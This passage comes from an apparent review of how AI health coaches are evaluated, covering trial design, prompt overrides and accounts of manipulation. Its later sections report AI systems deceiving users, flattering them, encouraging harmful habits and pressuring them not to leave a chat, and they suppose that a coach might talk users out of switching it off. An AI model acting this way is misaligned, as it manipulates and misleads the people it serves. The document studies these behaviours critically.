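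This is much better evidence of health benefit than any number of half-hour step counts, and it may be enough to justify offering the app in a health service that is short of coaches. However, the trial compared the app with a human-led programme and had no untreated group. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, the trial's protocol, relies on earlier evidence that the human-led programme works. If the remote version of that programme used in this trial did little, an app that matched it also did little, and the trial could not have detected this.

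Programmes with similar overall success rates can also have different strengths. In the AI group, 93.4% of people started the programme, compared with 82.7% in the human-coached group. If nobody reached the goals without starting, about 34% of those who started the AI programme reached them, compared with about 39% of those who started with a human coach. The AI programme might therefore have been better at getting people to start, and human coaches better at helping those who did. These figures are only suggestive, because the people who started one programme may differ from those who started the other.

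It is also unclear from this result whether the prompts helped. ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) reports that the app used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from results, for its push notifications. But *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* also lists personal recommendations, lessons and self-monitoring tools. Any of these features, including the scale, could have produced the benefit. The same analysis examines how engagement relates to clinical results and which features participants found useful. Neither can establish what caused the benefit, because more motivated participants could have both used the app more and lost more weight.

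Other evidence on diabetes prevention is thinner. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reviewed 11 studies and found only this one randomized trial. In another study it reviewed, AI-personalized messages did no better than fixed messages at reducing body mass index. That comparison is more relevant to a designer of prompts because it varies only the messages.

In blood pressure trials, the measured benefit of an app depends on the comparison group. *A Smartphone-Guided Digital Health Application for Hypertension* (Zietzer, Düsing and colleagues, 2025) found that an app lowered systolic pressure more than standard care did over 13 weeks. Persell's trial and myBPmyLife compared their programmes with self-monitoring and found no clear advantage. Perhaps much of the benefit of such apps comes from getting people to check their blood pressure, though the apps and patients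 also differed in other ways. In the 2025 trial, people with the app also followed their treatment more closely, so medication may account for some of the reduction.

The programme for the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August included a much larger test, *The ELFIE-HYPERTENSION Trial* (2026). According to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *The ELFIE-HYPERTENSION Randomized Clinical Trial*, the trial enrolled 930 people and compared the effects of an app and usual care on systolic pressure. Its size is sensible. Judging by the spread in Persell's results, a trial would need about 1,200 people with complete data for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 mmHg.

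However, the size of an effect doesn't show which of an app's features caused it. Another copy of the entry, on Syfrah, lists the app's features as a monitoring plan, pill reminders, graphs, a news feed and an AI chat coach. A large fall in blood pressure would justify offering the whole app, but it wouldn't show that the chat coach contributed.

### A trial that stops the prompts

A hybrid design can measure both what individual prompts do and what lasts after they stop. It randomizes people to groups at the start and randomizes prompts within some of those groups at each decision point. BariFit already combined the two kinds of randomization in one trial. For studying lasting effects, the important additions are a group that has the app without prompts and a period in which the prompts end. A six-month version might look like this:

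| Group | Weeks 1–12 | Weeks 13–24 |
|---|---|---|
| App only | App without prompts | App without prompts |
| Prompts, then none | App with randomized prompts | App without prompts |
| Prompts throughout | App with randomized prompts | App with randomized prompts |

Everyone wears the same tracker for all 24 weeks, and researchers measure blood pressure at the start, at week 12 and at week 24. During the first 12 weeks, the random draws show what a prompt does in the next half hour and whether its effect fades. At week 12, comparing the prompted groups with the app-only group shows what the whole schedule has added, including the effects of any compensation, learning or annoyance.

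The second half tests whether the change lasts. Suppose the prompted groups are walking 400 more steps a day than the app-only group at week 12. If the people whose prompts stop still walk 400 more at week 24, they have probably formed a habit and no longer need prompts. If they lose the advantage while the group with continuing prompts keeps it, the prompts work only while they continue, which could still be worthwhile. If both groups lose the advantage, the prompts have stopped working. If the people whose prompts stop end up walking less than those who never had any, they may have come to rely on the coach instead of their own initiative, which no half-hour outcome would reveal.

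Several trials already include part of this design. *Study design of the InTakeCare trial* describes a test of a programme to help people take blood pressure medication. Participants get either the programme or usual care for three months, then everyone gets usual care for two months. *Personalized Smartphone Messaging for Secondary Prevention After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, a 2026 trial in people who had had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, measured blood pressure at six and nine months. It also related message reading and other app use to blood pressure within the messaged group, and sensibly treats that analysis as a source of hypotheses. Neither trial has an app-only group, which would isolate the effect of the prompts.

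Benefits can outlast the active phase of a programme. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a trial by Ben-Yacov and colleagues in which 225 adults with prediabetes followed either an AI-personalized diet or a Mediterranean diet for six months. HbA1c fell by 0.16 points with the personalized diet and 0.08 with the Mediterranean diet, and the difference persisted through 12 months of follow-up. But the personalized programme also included a glucose sensor, feedback in an app and repeated contact, so the algorithm may have contributed little to the lasting benefit.

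Measuring only after a programme ends would also be a mistake. In *A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence*, while the programme ran, diastolic blood pressure (the lower number in a reading) fell 4.7 mmHg less with the game than without it (95% interval 1.9 to 7.5). In the follow-up period, the groups no longer differed significantly. The trial was small and the result may be due to chance, but without the earlier readings, researchers would have had no warning that the game might do harm.

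If the team removes the whole app along with the prompts during a withdrawal period, it can't tell whether any decline comes from losing the messages or the step counter. Some participants may also take off their trackers once the prompts stop, and these are probably the people who have stopped walking. The team could reduce this problem by paying everyone equally to keep wearing the device. An HbA1c test one month after the last prompt still largely reflects the period when prompts were running, so a trial that uses it should wait at least three months after prompts end before concluding that a benefit has lasted.

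## What dismissed, snoozed and disabled prompts reveal

An override is any act by which a user refuses or limits a coach's prompts. How people override prompts is useful evidence of how the coach treats them. Overrides also change which users a trial still measures, so a coach that drives people away can appear more effective as they leave.

### From ignoring a prompt to deleting the app

| What the user does | How long it lasts | Some possible reasons |
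|---|---|---|
| Ignores a prompt | One prompt | She didn't see it, was busy, or had already done the activity |
| Dismisses it or gives it a thumbs-down | One prompt | The message or the moment was wrong |
| Snoozes prompts | Hours | She is busy or wants some quiet |
| Limits their times or number | Until she changes the setting | She wants the help, but less of it |
| Disables prompts | Until she turns them back on | There are too many, they don't help, or she no longer needs them |
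| Deletes the app | Usually for good | Any of the above, or a fault in the app |

The right response to a dismissed prompt depends on why the user dismissed it. Suppose a user swipes away an after-dinner suggestion to take a walk. If she is putting a child to bed, the coach should try another time. If she has read the same suggestion ten times, the designers should write new ones. If she now cares more about sleep than steps, no walking suggestion will suit her. If she likes walking but doesn't want a phone telling her when to do it, the coach should stop sending her prompts.

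People who take stronger action, such as deleting an app, don't necessarily object more strongly to its prompts. Winkens, Sonneveld and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Receptivity and Feasibility of Just-In-Time Support for Healthy Food Choices* that their app, EetWijzer, drained phone batteries. Someone might delete an app for that reason despite liking its messages, or keep it for a month while ignoring and resenting every message.

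### How apps record the reason

In HeartSteps, a suggestion that the user neither rated nor snoozed disappeared from the lock screen after 30 minutes. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user disliked the idea or the timing, and the user may never have noticed a suggestion that disappeared.

Other apps ask users directly whether a suggestion suits them. Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025) tested one called LogMe in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*. It suggested short wellbeing tasks to 70 students in India for two weeks. After each hourly notification, students reported what they were doing, saw a task such as neck rolls, and answered "yes", "no" or "yes, but not feasible right now". The third answer shows that a student was willing to do the task but not at that moment. One participant, for example, was happy to do neck rolls when studying alone but would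 have been embarrassed to do them in a library.

LogMe's algorithm then lost some of this information by scoring acceptance as 1, rejection as 0 and "later" as 0.5. A task that every student would do later averages 0.5, and so does a task that half of them accept and half reject. A coach should move the first task to a better time and offer the second only to people who like it. EetWijzer kept the reasons apart by asking separately, after each prompt, whether the place and the time suited the user.

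Prompts can be badly timed even when users choose the times. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, analysed a trial in which 69 people reported when they usually brushed their teeth and had prompts scheduled for those times for 70 days. In 47.6% of the 1,808 mornings and evenings with both a prompt and brushing, the participant had already brushed when the prompt arrived, so ignoring it wasn't a refusal.

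The researchers attribute the mismatch to routines that shift while the schedule stays fixed. But a prompt set for someone's usual brushing time would arrive late about half the time even if her routine never changed. Sending every prompt earlier wouldn't be enough, because when brushing did follow a prompt, it came 2.2 hours later on average. Their solution is an algorithm that keeps updating its estimate of when each person will brush.

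### What the receptivity studies found

Receptivity is a person's ability and willingness to take in a prompt and act on it at a given moment. Short studies usually find that it is high. LogMe's students answered 8,162 of 10,687 notifications, or 76%. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* (2025), 81% of older adults with memory problems answered a chatbot's daily notification. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (2025) reports that participants completed 85% of its surveys and didn't find them very demanding.

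These rates are probably higher than a company should expect. Sahu and colleagues excluded four students who answered fewer than 20 notifications, and two weeks is too short for much fatigue to build up. Response can fall even within a week, though. In *The Feasibility of Smartwatch Micro–Ecological Momentary Assessment for Tracking Eating Patterns* (2026), Malaysian children's median response to survey prompts on a watch fell from 83% on the first day to 58% on the seventh. Differences between children accounted for only about 21% of the variation in whether they answered. The rest was variation within the same child, which suggests that the moment a prompt arrived mattered more than which child received it, although some of that variation was chance.

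A longer trial among people seeking help for gambling had a much lower response rate. Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues (2025) report in *GamblingLess* that 192 users completed 32% of their three daily check-ins over 28 days. The missed check-ins were poor evidence that users had rejected the programme. Of the 161 who answered a survey afterwards, 52% wanted less frequent check-ins, but 58% wanted the programme to last longer and 77% preferred a mix of prompts and help they could open themselves. Users who completed more check-ins were no more likely to have recovered or improved six months later.

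The findings on timing are harder to use. Winkens and colleagues found that EetWijzer's users were most open to prompts at home and in supermarkets, but only 14 people took part. LogMe's students were more willing to do a task while exercising or eating than while relaxing. However, the app offered different tasks in each situation, because the team had removed those that other students considered impractical there. Students may be willing to do a more suitable task while relaxing.

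Hassanzadeh, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Moment*, looked more closely at why people skip prompts. They suggested a one-minute task to 22 adults each day for two weeks, and participants reported doing 82.5% of the tasks. In interviews, participants described four obstacles to doing the rest: the time was bad, the place was wrong, something was missing (such as a healthy snack), or the task took more mental effort than its length suggested. They often told themselves they would do a task later, but most admitted that they rarely did. Counting "later" as half an acceptance, as LogMe did, may therefore overstate a coach's effectiveness.

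### When silence leads to more prompts

Designers disagree about what a coach should do when a user stops responding. *Optimizing Usability of Digital Health Interventions for Nondigitally Native Adults* (2026) lists lack of engagement among the signs that a person may need support. That is reasonable for someone who can't work out how to use an app, but it also gives a coach a reason to keep contacting someone who wants to be left alone.

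A trial of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, will test both personal messages and pauses as responses to inactivity among people with chronic pain. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) sets out the trial's initial rules. After 24 hours without any use, the app sends a personal message about a problem the user has mentioned. After seven days, it tells them it is pausing, lets them opt back in, and sends nothing for three days. If they answer morning check-ins but ignore evening ones for a week, it stops the evening ones.

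If her weekly depression and anxiety score gets worse, the app overrides the pauses and returns to two notifications a day, though she can opt out. The case for this is strong, since people may withdraw when they most need help. But a user who has stopped responding in a bad week may then get more messages.

The trial's short-term outcome is engagement, which is a poor test of the pauses because a user who feels relieved and stays away for a month would count as a failure. The team also measures depression and anxiety, which will better show whether leaving people alone harms them.

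### How switching off inflates the measured effect

Suppose 100 people use a walking coach. A prompt adds 50 steps for 60 of them and nothing for the other 40, so the average effect is 30 steps. After two weeks, the 40 get tired of the prompts and switch them off. A micro-randomized trial measures effects only when people are available to receive prompts, so its estimate rises to 50 steps, although the prompts have not become more effective for anyone.

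The new estimate is correct for the people who still accept prompts. It is a misleading description of what the coach does for everyone who installed it, and it can lead a company to choose the worse of two versions:

| | Gentle version | Pushy version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who still accept prompts | 100 | 60 |
| Extra steps per prompt for each of the 60 who respond | 50 | 45 |
| Measured effect per prompt | 30 | 45 |
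| Total extra steps from one round of prompts | 3,000 | 2,700 |

The pushy version does slightly less for the people who stay, but its measured effect is higher because it has driven away the people it wasn't helping.

Researchers often select for willing users before the analysis starts. The JOOL trial left out people with notifications switched off, and *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* left out HeartSteps participants who never used the app. There can be good reasons for these exclusions, but the results then apply only to people who hadn't already refused.

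The best remedy is to analyse everyone the trial randomized. The app can keep making its random draws for users who have switched prompts off, without sending them anything, while their wristbands continue to count steps. In the example, comparing all the draws for a prompt with all the draws for no prompt gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 steps, which is again the average benefit to the original 100. This method requires step data from users even after they switch prompts off. If deleting the app also ends the step count, the researchers must find another way to follow those people.

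### Treating an override as an outcome

Researchers can also estimate how often prompts cause people to refuse later ones. They can do this for disabling prompts or deleting the app, because people also do these things when no prompt was sent. Nobody can dismiss a message that never came, so to study dismissals, researchers need to randomize between two kinds of message and compare them.

Small increases in refusal add up over many prompts. Suppose 0.6% of users disable prompts in the day after receiving one, compared with 0.2% when no prompt is sent. The prompt has raised the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If each of three prompts a day adds that much risk, then after 30 days the coach will have lost about 30% of the users who would otherwise have stayed (1 − 0.996⁹⁰). The distal effect described in the previous section includes the benefit lost because the coach can no longer prompt these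 users.

Trials should therefore report how each prompt affects users' availability for later prompts, and report each reason for unavailability separately, so that users who are already walking aren't counted with users who have snoozed the coach for 12 hours.

### Whether refusals measure autonomy

Overrides are useful evidence of whether a coach respects a user's right to decide, because users make them in daily life, when the prompt affects them, and don't have to remember weeks later how they felt. If one message leads people to disable prompts three times as often as another, users probably welcome it less. Evaluators can also check whether the coach obeys overrides, and a coach that keeps writing to someone who has told it to stop fails regardless of its other results.

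A simple count of refusals is hard to interpret. A high count may mean that the coach is bad, but it may also mean that users feel free to say no and know that it works. A coach with a snooze button on every message will get more snoozes than one that hides the option in its settings, but it is probably more respectful.

When users refuse few prompts, they may be consenting to them, finding it difficult to refuse, or giving in. A participant in Hassanzadeh and colleagues' study explained doing a task by saying of the notification, "The icon kept staring at me, so I eventually did it". The study's records would show only that the participant completed the task.

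Override rates are most useful for comparing messages within one app, where refusing takes the same effort each time. They are a poor basis for ranking different apps, and they can't reveal influence that works by stopping people from refusing, which some companion apps attempt.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

People naturally decline further conversation by saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how apps that offer AI friends and partners respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and announce that it was leaving, 200 times in each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing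 companion called Flourish, never used such pressure, which shows that companies can build companions that let users leave without it.

The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye, and they randomized its reply:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further time in the chat |
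|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you", and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Two other tactics raised engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger helped explain why they sent more messages after every kind of pressure. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and about three-quarters of the users had said again that they were leaving.

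Everyone had the same prominent button for ending the conversation, so the experiment changed only how awkward it was to leave. It closely resembles a trial that randomizes how easy it is to refuse. Its main weakness is that participants said goodbye because the study told them to. People with their own reason to leave, such as a train to catch, may be harder to keep in the conversation.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The pleading and the arm-grabbing raised this rating considerably. The curiosity hook didn't (43 on a 100-point scale, against 46 for a neutral reply), even though people rated it as more manipulative. Counting deleted apps would therefore probably not reveal the effect of the curiosity hook, the tactic that kept people longest.

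A health coach could also keep users talking after they try to leave, even without professing love. For example, a user types that she is done for today, and the coach replies that it has noticed something interesting about her sleep. If the company measures engagement, her next five messages count as a success. The company would do better to record every attempt to end a conversation and treat messages after a goodbye as a possible warning sign.

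### Randomizing how easy it is to refuse

Researchers could find out how much of a low refusal rate is due to the difficulty of stopping prompts by randomizing that difficulty. In one group, each prompt would have a button that stops all prompts with a single tap. The other group would get the same prompts without the button and would have to go to the app's settings to stop them.

Suppose that after a month, 250 of 1,000 people in the one-tap group have stopped their prompts, compared with 30 of 1,000 in the settings group. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, about 220 more people in the settings group would have stopped their prompts if they could have done so with one tap. That is 23% of the 970 who left their prompts on and seemed content.

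Step counts would show whether those unwanted prompts made people walk more. If both groups walk equally far, the company has been bothering people without helping them. If the one-tap group walks less, some people are turning down help that works. The trial can measure that difference, but whether it justifies making refusal harder is a moral question.

Some of the 250 may have pressed the button on a whim, simply because it was visible. The app could check by asking them once, a week later, whether they want the prompts back. If most say yes, counting button presses overestimates how many people wanted to stop.

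The team should assign the one-tap button by person, because someone who has learned how to stop the prompts will still know how the next day. A milder button, such as "not today", could vary from prompt to prompt. Neither test should make refusal harder than it already is in the product, since researchers can learn what they need by making it easier for some people.

### What a coach learns when acceptance is its reward

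An algorithm that learns from users' responses will adapt to whatever its designers count as success. In LogMe, success meant only that a student said they would do a task. The tasks ranged from breathing exercises and journal writing to funny videos and mobile games. Nothing in this reward would lead the algorithm to choose a breathing exercise over a video that more students agree to watch. The harm in this case is small, but a language model has many more ways to get users to agree.

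*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to do so. When only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the model learned to recognize them and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a check on average users would have found little wrong.

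In a flight-booking task where the booking tool always failed, models learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose what those users would reward, the experiment shows what such training can produce but gives little evidence of how often it would happen with real people.

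Companies have since seen milder versions with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. This probably contributed, but it was one of several changes, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests seemed to like it. It is clearer why the A/B tests failed, since they relied on much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

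A live test at Meta isolates the effect of the reward better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted heart reactions, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so under heavy training the model began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This moved conversations towards a goodbye whether or not the user wanted to leave, just as companion apps discourage goodbyes without regard to what the user wants.

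A coach penalized for every override might learn to send fewer and better prompts, but if it can hold a conversation, it might also learn to talk people out of switching it off. Rewarding a measure outside the app, such as steps, removes the direct incentive to win approval, though making users feel guilty can also raise step counts. Whatever the reward, designers should keep the off switch out of the model's control, so that pressing it stops the prompts at once, without giving the coach a chance to reply.

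## How to tell manipulation from help, and how to measure it

An off switch that works immediately protects users who want to stop, but not users whom the coach has talked out of stopping, so evaluators also have to judge the coach's influence. Extreme cases are easy to classify. A coach helps a user when it points out that a walk after dinner would complete the plan she made on Sunday, and it manipulates her when it invents a health scare to get her to exercise. Philosophers disagree about what separates help from manipulation, which matters to evaluators because different accounts call for different measurements.

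### Four accounts of manipulation

The simplest account of manipulation is that it bypasses reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that a person can inspect and reject. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example of manipulation if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a problem with using this account as a definition. A strict reading excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the target is thinking the whole time, but a reading that counts any non-rational influence includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

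Some philosophers have responded by giving up the word "bypass". Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning but interferes with it, so that the target responds badly to the reasons she has. This account covers the guilt trip but leaves open which reasons count. A tired user has reasons both to walk and to stay on the sofa, and someone has to decide which the coach may play down.

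Robert Noggle's account gives evaluators more specific criteria. In his view, a manipulator tries to induce a faulty mental state, which can be a false belief, attention to something that doesn't matter for the decision, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. A coach does this if it tells a healthy 25-year-old that her heart is at risk, or fills her screen with a streak counter when what matters is whether her knee has healed.

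Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain. If a coach repeats an accurate reminder every ten minutes until the user goes for a walk, the user may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In a 2025 version of the theory, Noggle answers that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That fits a user who gives in and regrets it, but it fits less well if going for a walk is a sensible way to stop the reminders.

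*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, where "hidden" means that she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. The definition fits software well because an app can detect when a user is tired or insecure and adjust what it shows her without her noticing.

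Yet people also manipulate each other openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who do this are trying to hide their tactic and failing. They argue that once the target knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other factor in her decision.

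Klenk objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would depend on how alert the target is. A salesman's trick would stop being manipulation if the customer spotted it. This objection is strong for coaches, because a user can know that a streak exists to keep her coming back and still feel unable to break it.

Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On this account, influence is manipulative if the influencer picks a method to get someone to do something without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do it. Klenk first called this carelessness, then renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan carefully.

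The indifference account may count too much as manipulation. Suppose a bandit rewarded only for steps sends "Rain starts at six, so now is a good time to walk". The user gets a good reason, but the bandit chose the message because it had worked before. By Klenk's definition this is manipulation, and so is almost everything sent by a coach that learns from behaviour. Klenk acknowledges that the definition may class too many AI systems as manipulative, but replies in part that manipulation in this sense isn't always wrong, since parents of small children do it all the time. Klenk also suggests comparing the chosen method with one chosen to reveal reasons. An evaluator could have a second system pick the most informative message at each decision point, then count how often the coach picked the same one.

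Accounts of manipulation that require an intent to mislead have trouble with algorithms, which have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system much like a bandit algorithm could end up using tactics people would call manipulative in a human. Under these accounts, the algorithm can't manipulate anyone, but users get the same messages whether or not this counts as manipulation.

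Evaluators can start before philosophers agree on what counts as manipulation. Barnhill suggests that in applied work it is often more useful to identify the feature that makes people suspect manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. A trial can measure false claims, hidden tactics and pressure separately.

### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish process harm, which comes from the way a system persuades someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what she believes or does as a result. A coach can cause either one without the other:

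| | The user benefits | The user suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Accurate facts about walking get her moving | Accurate facts about diet lead her into an eating disorder |
| Manipulation | An invented health scare gets her moving | Shame drives her to train on an injured knee |

In a trial that measured only steps and blood pressure, the invented health scare would look like a success. Outcomes also depend heavily on the person. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that tracking calories can help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight, which is one reason they concentrate on process. Process is also hard to judge, because the same fitness coach may both cite sound evidence about exercise and shame the client about her body.

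El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation in itself harms autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If so, a trial that counts manipulative messages should also measure how well users can still decide for themselves.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the main European rule on AI manipulation, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes a companion rule against exploiting people's vulnerabilities,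 which has the same condition.

The ban on manipulation can apply even without intent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so a company can't escape it by blaming a bandit algorithm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so large, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the ban. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains what the system is for and how it works.

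A coach that uses guilt to get healthy adults to walk more is probably outside the Article 5 ban, since the likely result is some resentment and better fitness. A coach that shames a user with an eating disorder into skipping meals could well be covered. Compliance with Article 5 shows that a coach is unlikely to cause serious harm through manipulation, but it doesn't show that the coach treats people fairly. Consumer protection law still applies to coaches that fall outside the ban.

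### Five hard cases

A coach can often state the same fact as a gain or as a loss. "Walk tonight and you'll reach your weekly goal" and "Skip tonight and you'll miss your weekly goal" are both true, but people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Susser and colleagues list framing among the ways to influence people covertly.

A coach has to use some wording, but that doesn't by itself justify using whichever wording works best. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. A better defence of a warning about loss is that missing the goal may matter to the user about as much as the message implies. By that standard, "you'll miss your weekly goal" is usually acceptable, but "you'll lose everything you've worked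 for" is not. A safer option is to state both the loss and the corresponding gain, though this makes the message longer.

Guilt is more troubling, even when it concerns a goal the user set herself. "You planned three walks this week and have taken one" is a fact, and she may reasonably feel a pang if she cares about the goal. "You've let yourself down again" invites more guilt than a missed walk deserves, so Noggle would count it as manipulation. It is harder to classify as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, because nothing about the message is hidden.

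Even when guilt helps a user do what she had already decided to do, a coach can rarely justify using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman going back to an abusive partner she has chosen to leave. The friend may be justified, but an honest approach would still have been better. A missed walk poses little danger by comparison, and a coach can nearly always send a plain reminder instead.

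Some users ask for pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly submit to persuasion when they want help with their weight or a new skill. If a user chooses a drill-sergeant mode, the shouting hides nothing and probably doesn't deceive her. But she has consented only to what she understood. Someone who asked for blunt reminders has not agreed to invented health risks, or to messages whose real purpose is to keep her subscribed. She may also have changed her mind since she chose the mode.

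The most difficult case is a user who asks the coach to keep pushing after she says no. If the coach does so, it overrides her current decision to respect her earlier one. One compromise is to set a limit in advance, such as a single follow-up after she declines a workout.

Flattery can get people walking too. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which, under some conditions, people thought better of an interaction with a computer that praised or flattered them. But a coach that calls an ordinary pace outstanding is deceiving the user, however far she then walks. A true statement, such as "You walked on a day you said would be hard", can be just as encouraging. Few people mind when human trainers tell small lies about performance. But in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues for holding AI to stricter standards than people, prompted by the scale on which language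 models could deceive. A user who hears that every walk was outstanding also can't tell when she has improved, and may enter a race she isn't ready for.

The last case is the hardest to detect. A woman starts using a coach because she wants more energy for her children. A year later she goes for a walk alone during family dinner to protect her streak, and she says she loves it. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in small steps that people may not notice. Each message she received might be acceptable on its own, so testing single messages could miss the problem.

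People's wants also change for good reasons. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may learn that she enjoys it, and a coach that helped her find this out has done her a favour. Another runner may get so many rewards for her streak that keeping it up displaces her original goal. Both may give the same answer when asked whether they are glad of the change. To tell how each change happened, evaluators need to know what the user wanted at the start and what the coach rewarded along the way.

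### Why satisfaction can't settle the matter

Good user ratings can't rule out manipulation, though companies accused of it often cite them. An influence strong enough to change what people do may also change how they rate it. Flattery can improve ratings directly. Users in OpenAI's tests seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that the company soon withdrew. People also can't complain about an influence they haven't noticed.

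Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an honest coach, and 80% are satisfied with one that exaggerates their progress. Knowing that a user is satisfied then doesn't help us tell which coach she has. The honest coach may even get lower satisfaction ratings, because it sometimes has to tell people their plan isn't working.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it can reveal burden, such as when users find a coach exhausting. But a coach can score high while using any of the kinds of manipulation discussed above, so evaluators also need measures that a manipulative coach is less likely to pass.

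### Rating the messages

The most direct way to measure manipulation is to have people or another language model read the coach's messages and mark manipulative cues such as false urgency, threats or appeals to guilt. This measures the coach's tactics whether or not they changed anyone's behaviour, and a company can do it before release.

Raters usually see a message without its context, so they can't tell whether "Only two days left" is false urgency with an invented deadline or useful information for a user who has a race on Sunday. They also miss when a coach chose an accurate message because the user was feeling insecure, and they miss slow changes spread over hundreds of messages. A high count of manipulative cues doesn't mean that the influence worked, either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that the two did not consistently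 occur together in Google DeepMind's experiments.

When manipulation is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and a rater catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only around 15% of the flagged messages are manipulative. A company that reported every flagged message as manipulative would overstate the number of manipulative messages about sixfold.

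### Telling users how the influence works

The most natural test of the hidden-influence account is to compare a message's effect with and without a note explaining how it works, such as "We mention what you'd lose because people respond more to losses." If the influence depends on secrecy, the note should weaken it.

Experiments suggest that many nudges still work when people are told about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had an option already selected. Some people were told beforehand that the default might sway them, and others were told afterwards and could revise their answers. The defaults still influenced their choices. In *Nudging healthy food choices* (2016), Kroese and colleagues moved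 healthier products to the till in snack shops at Dutch railway stations. Sales of those products increased, and a sign explaining the change made no detectable difference.

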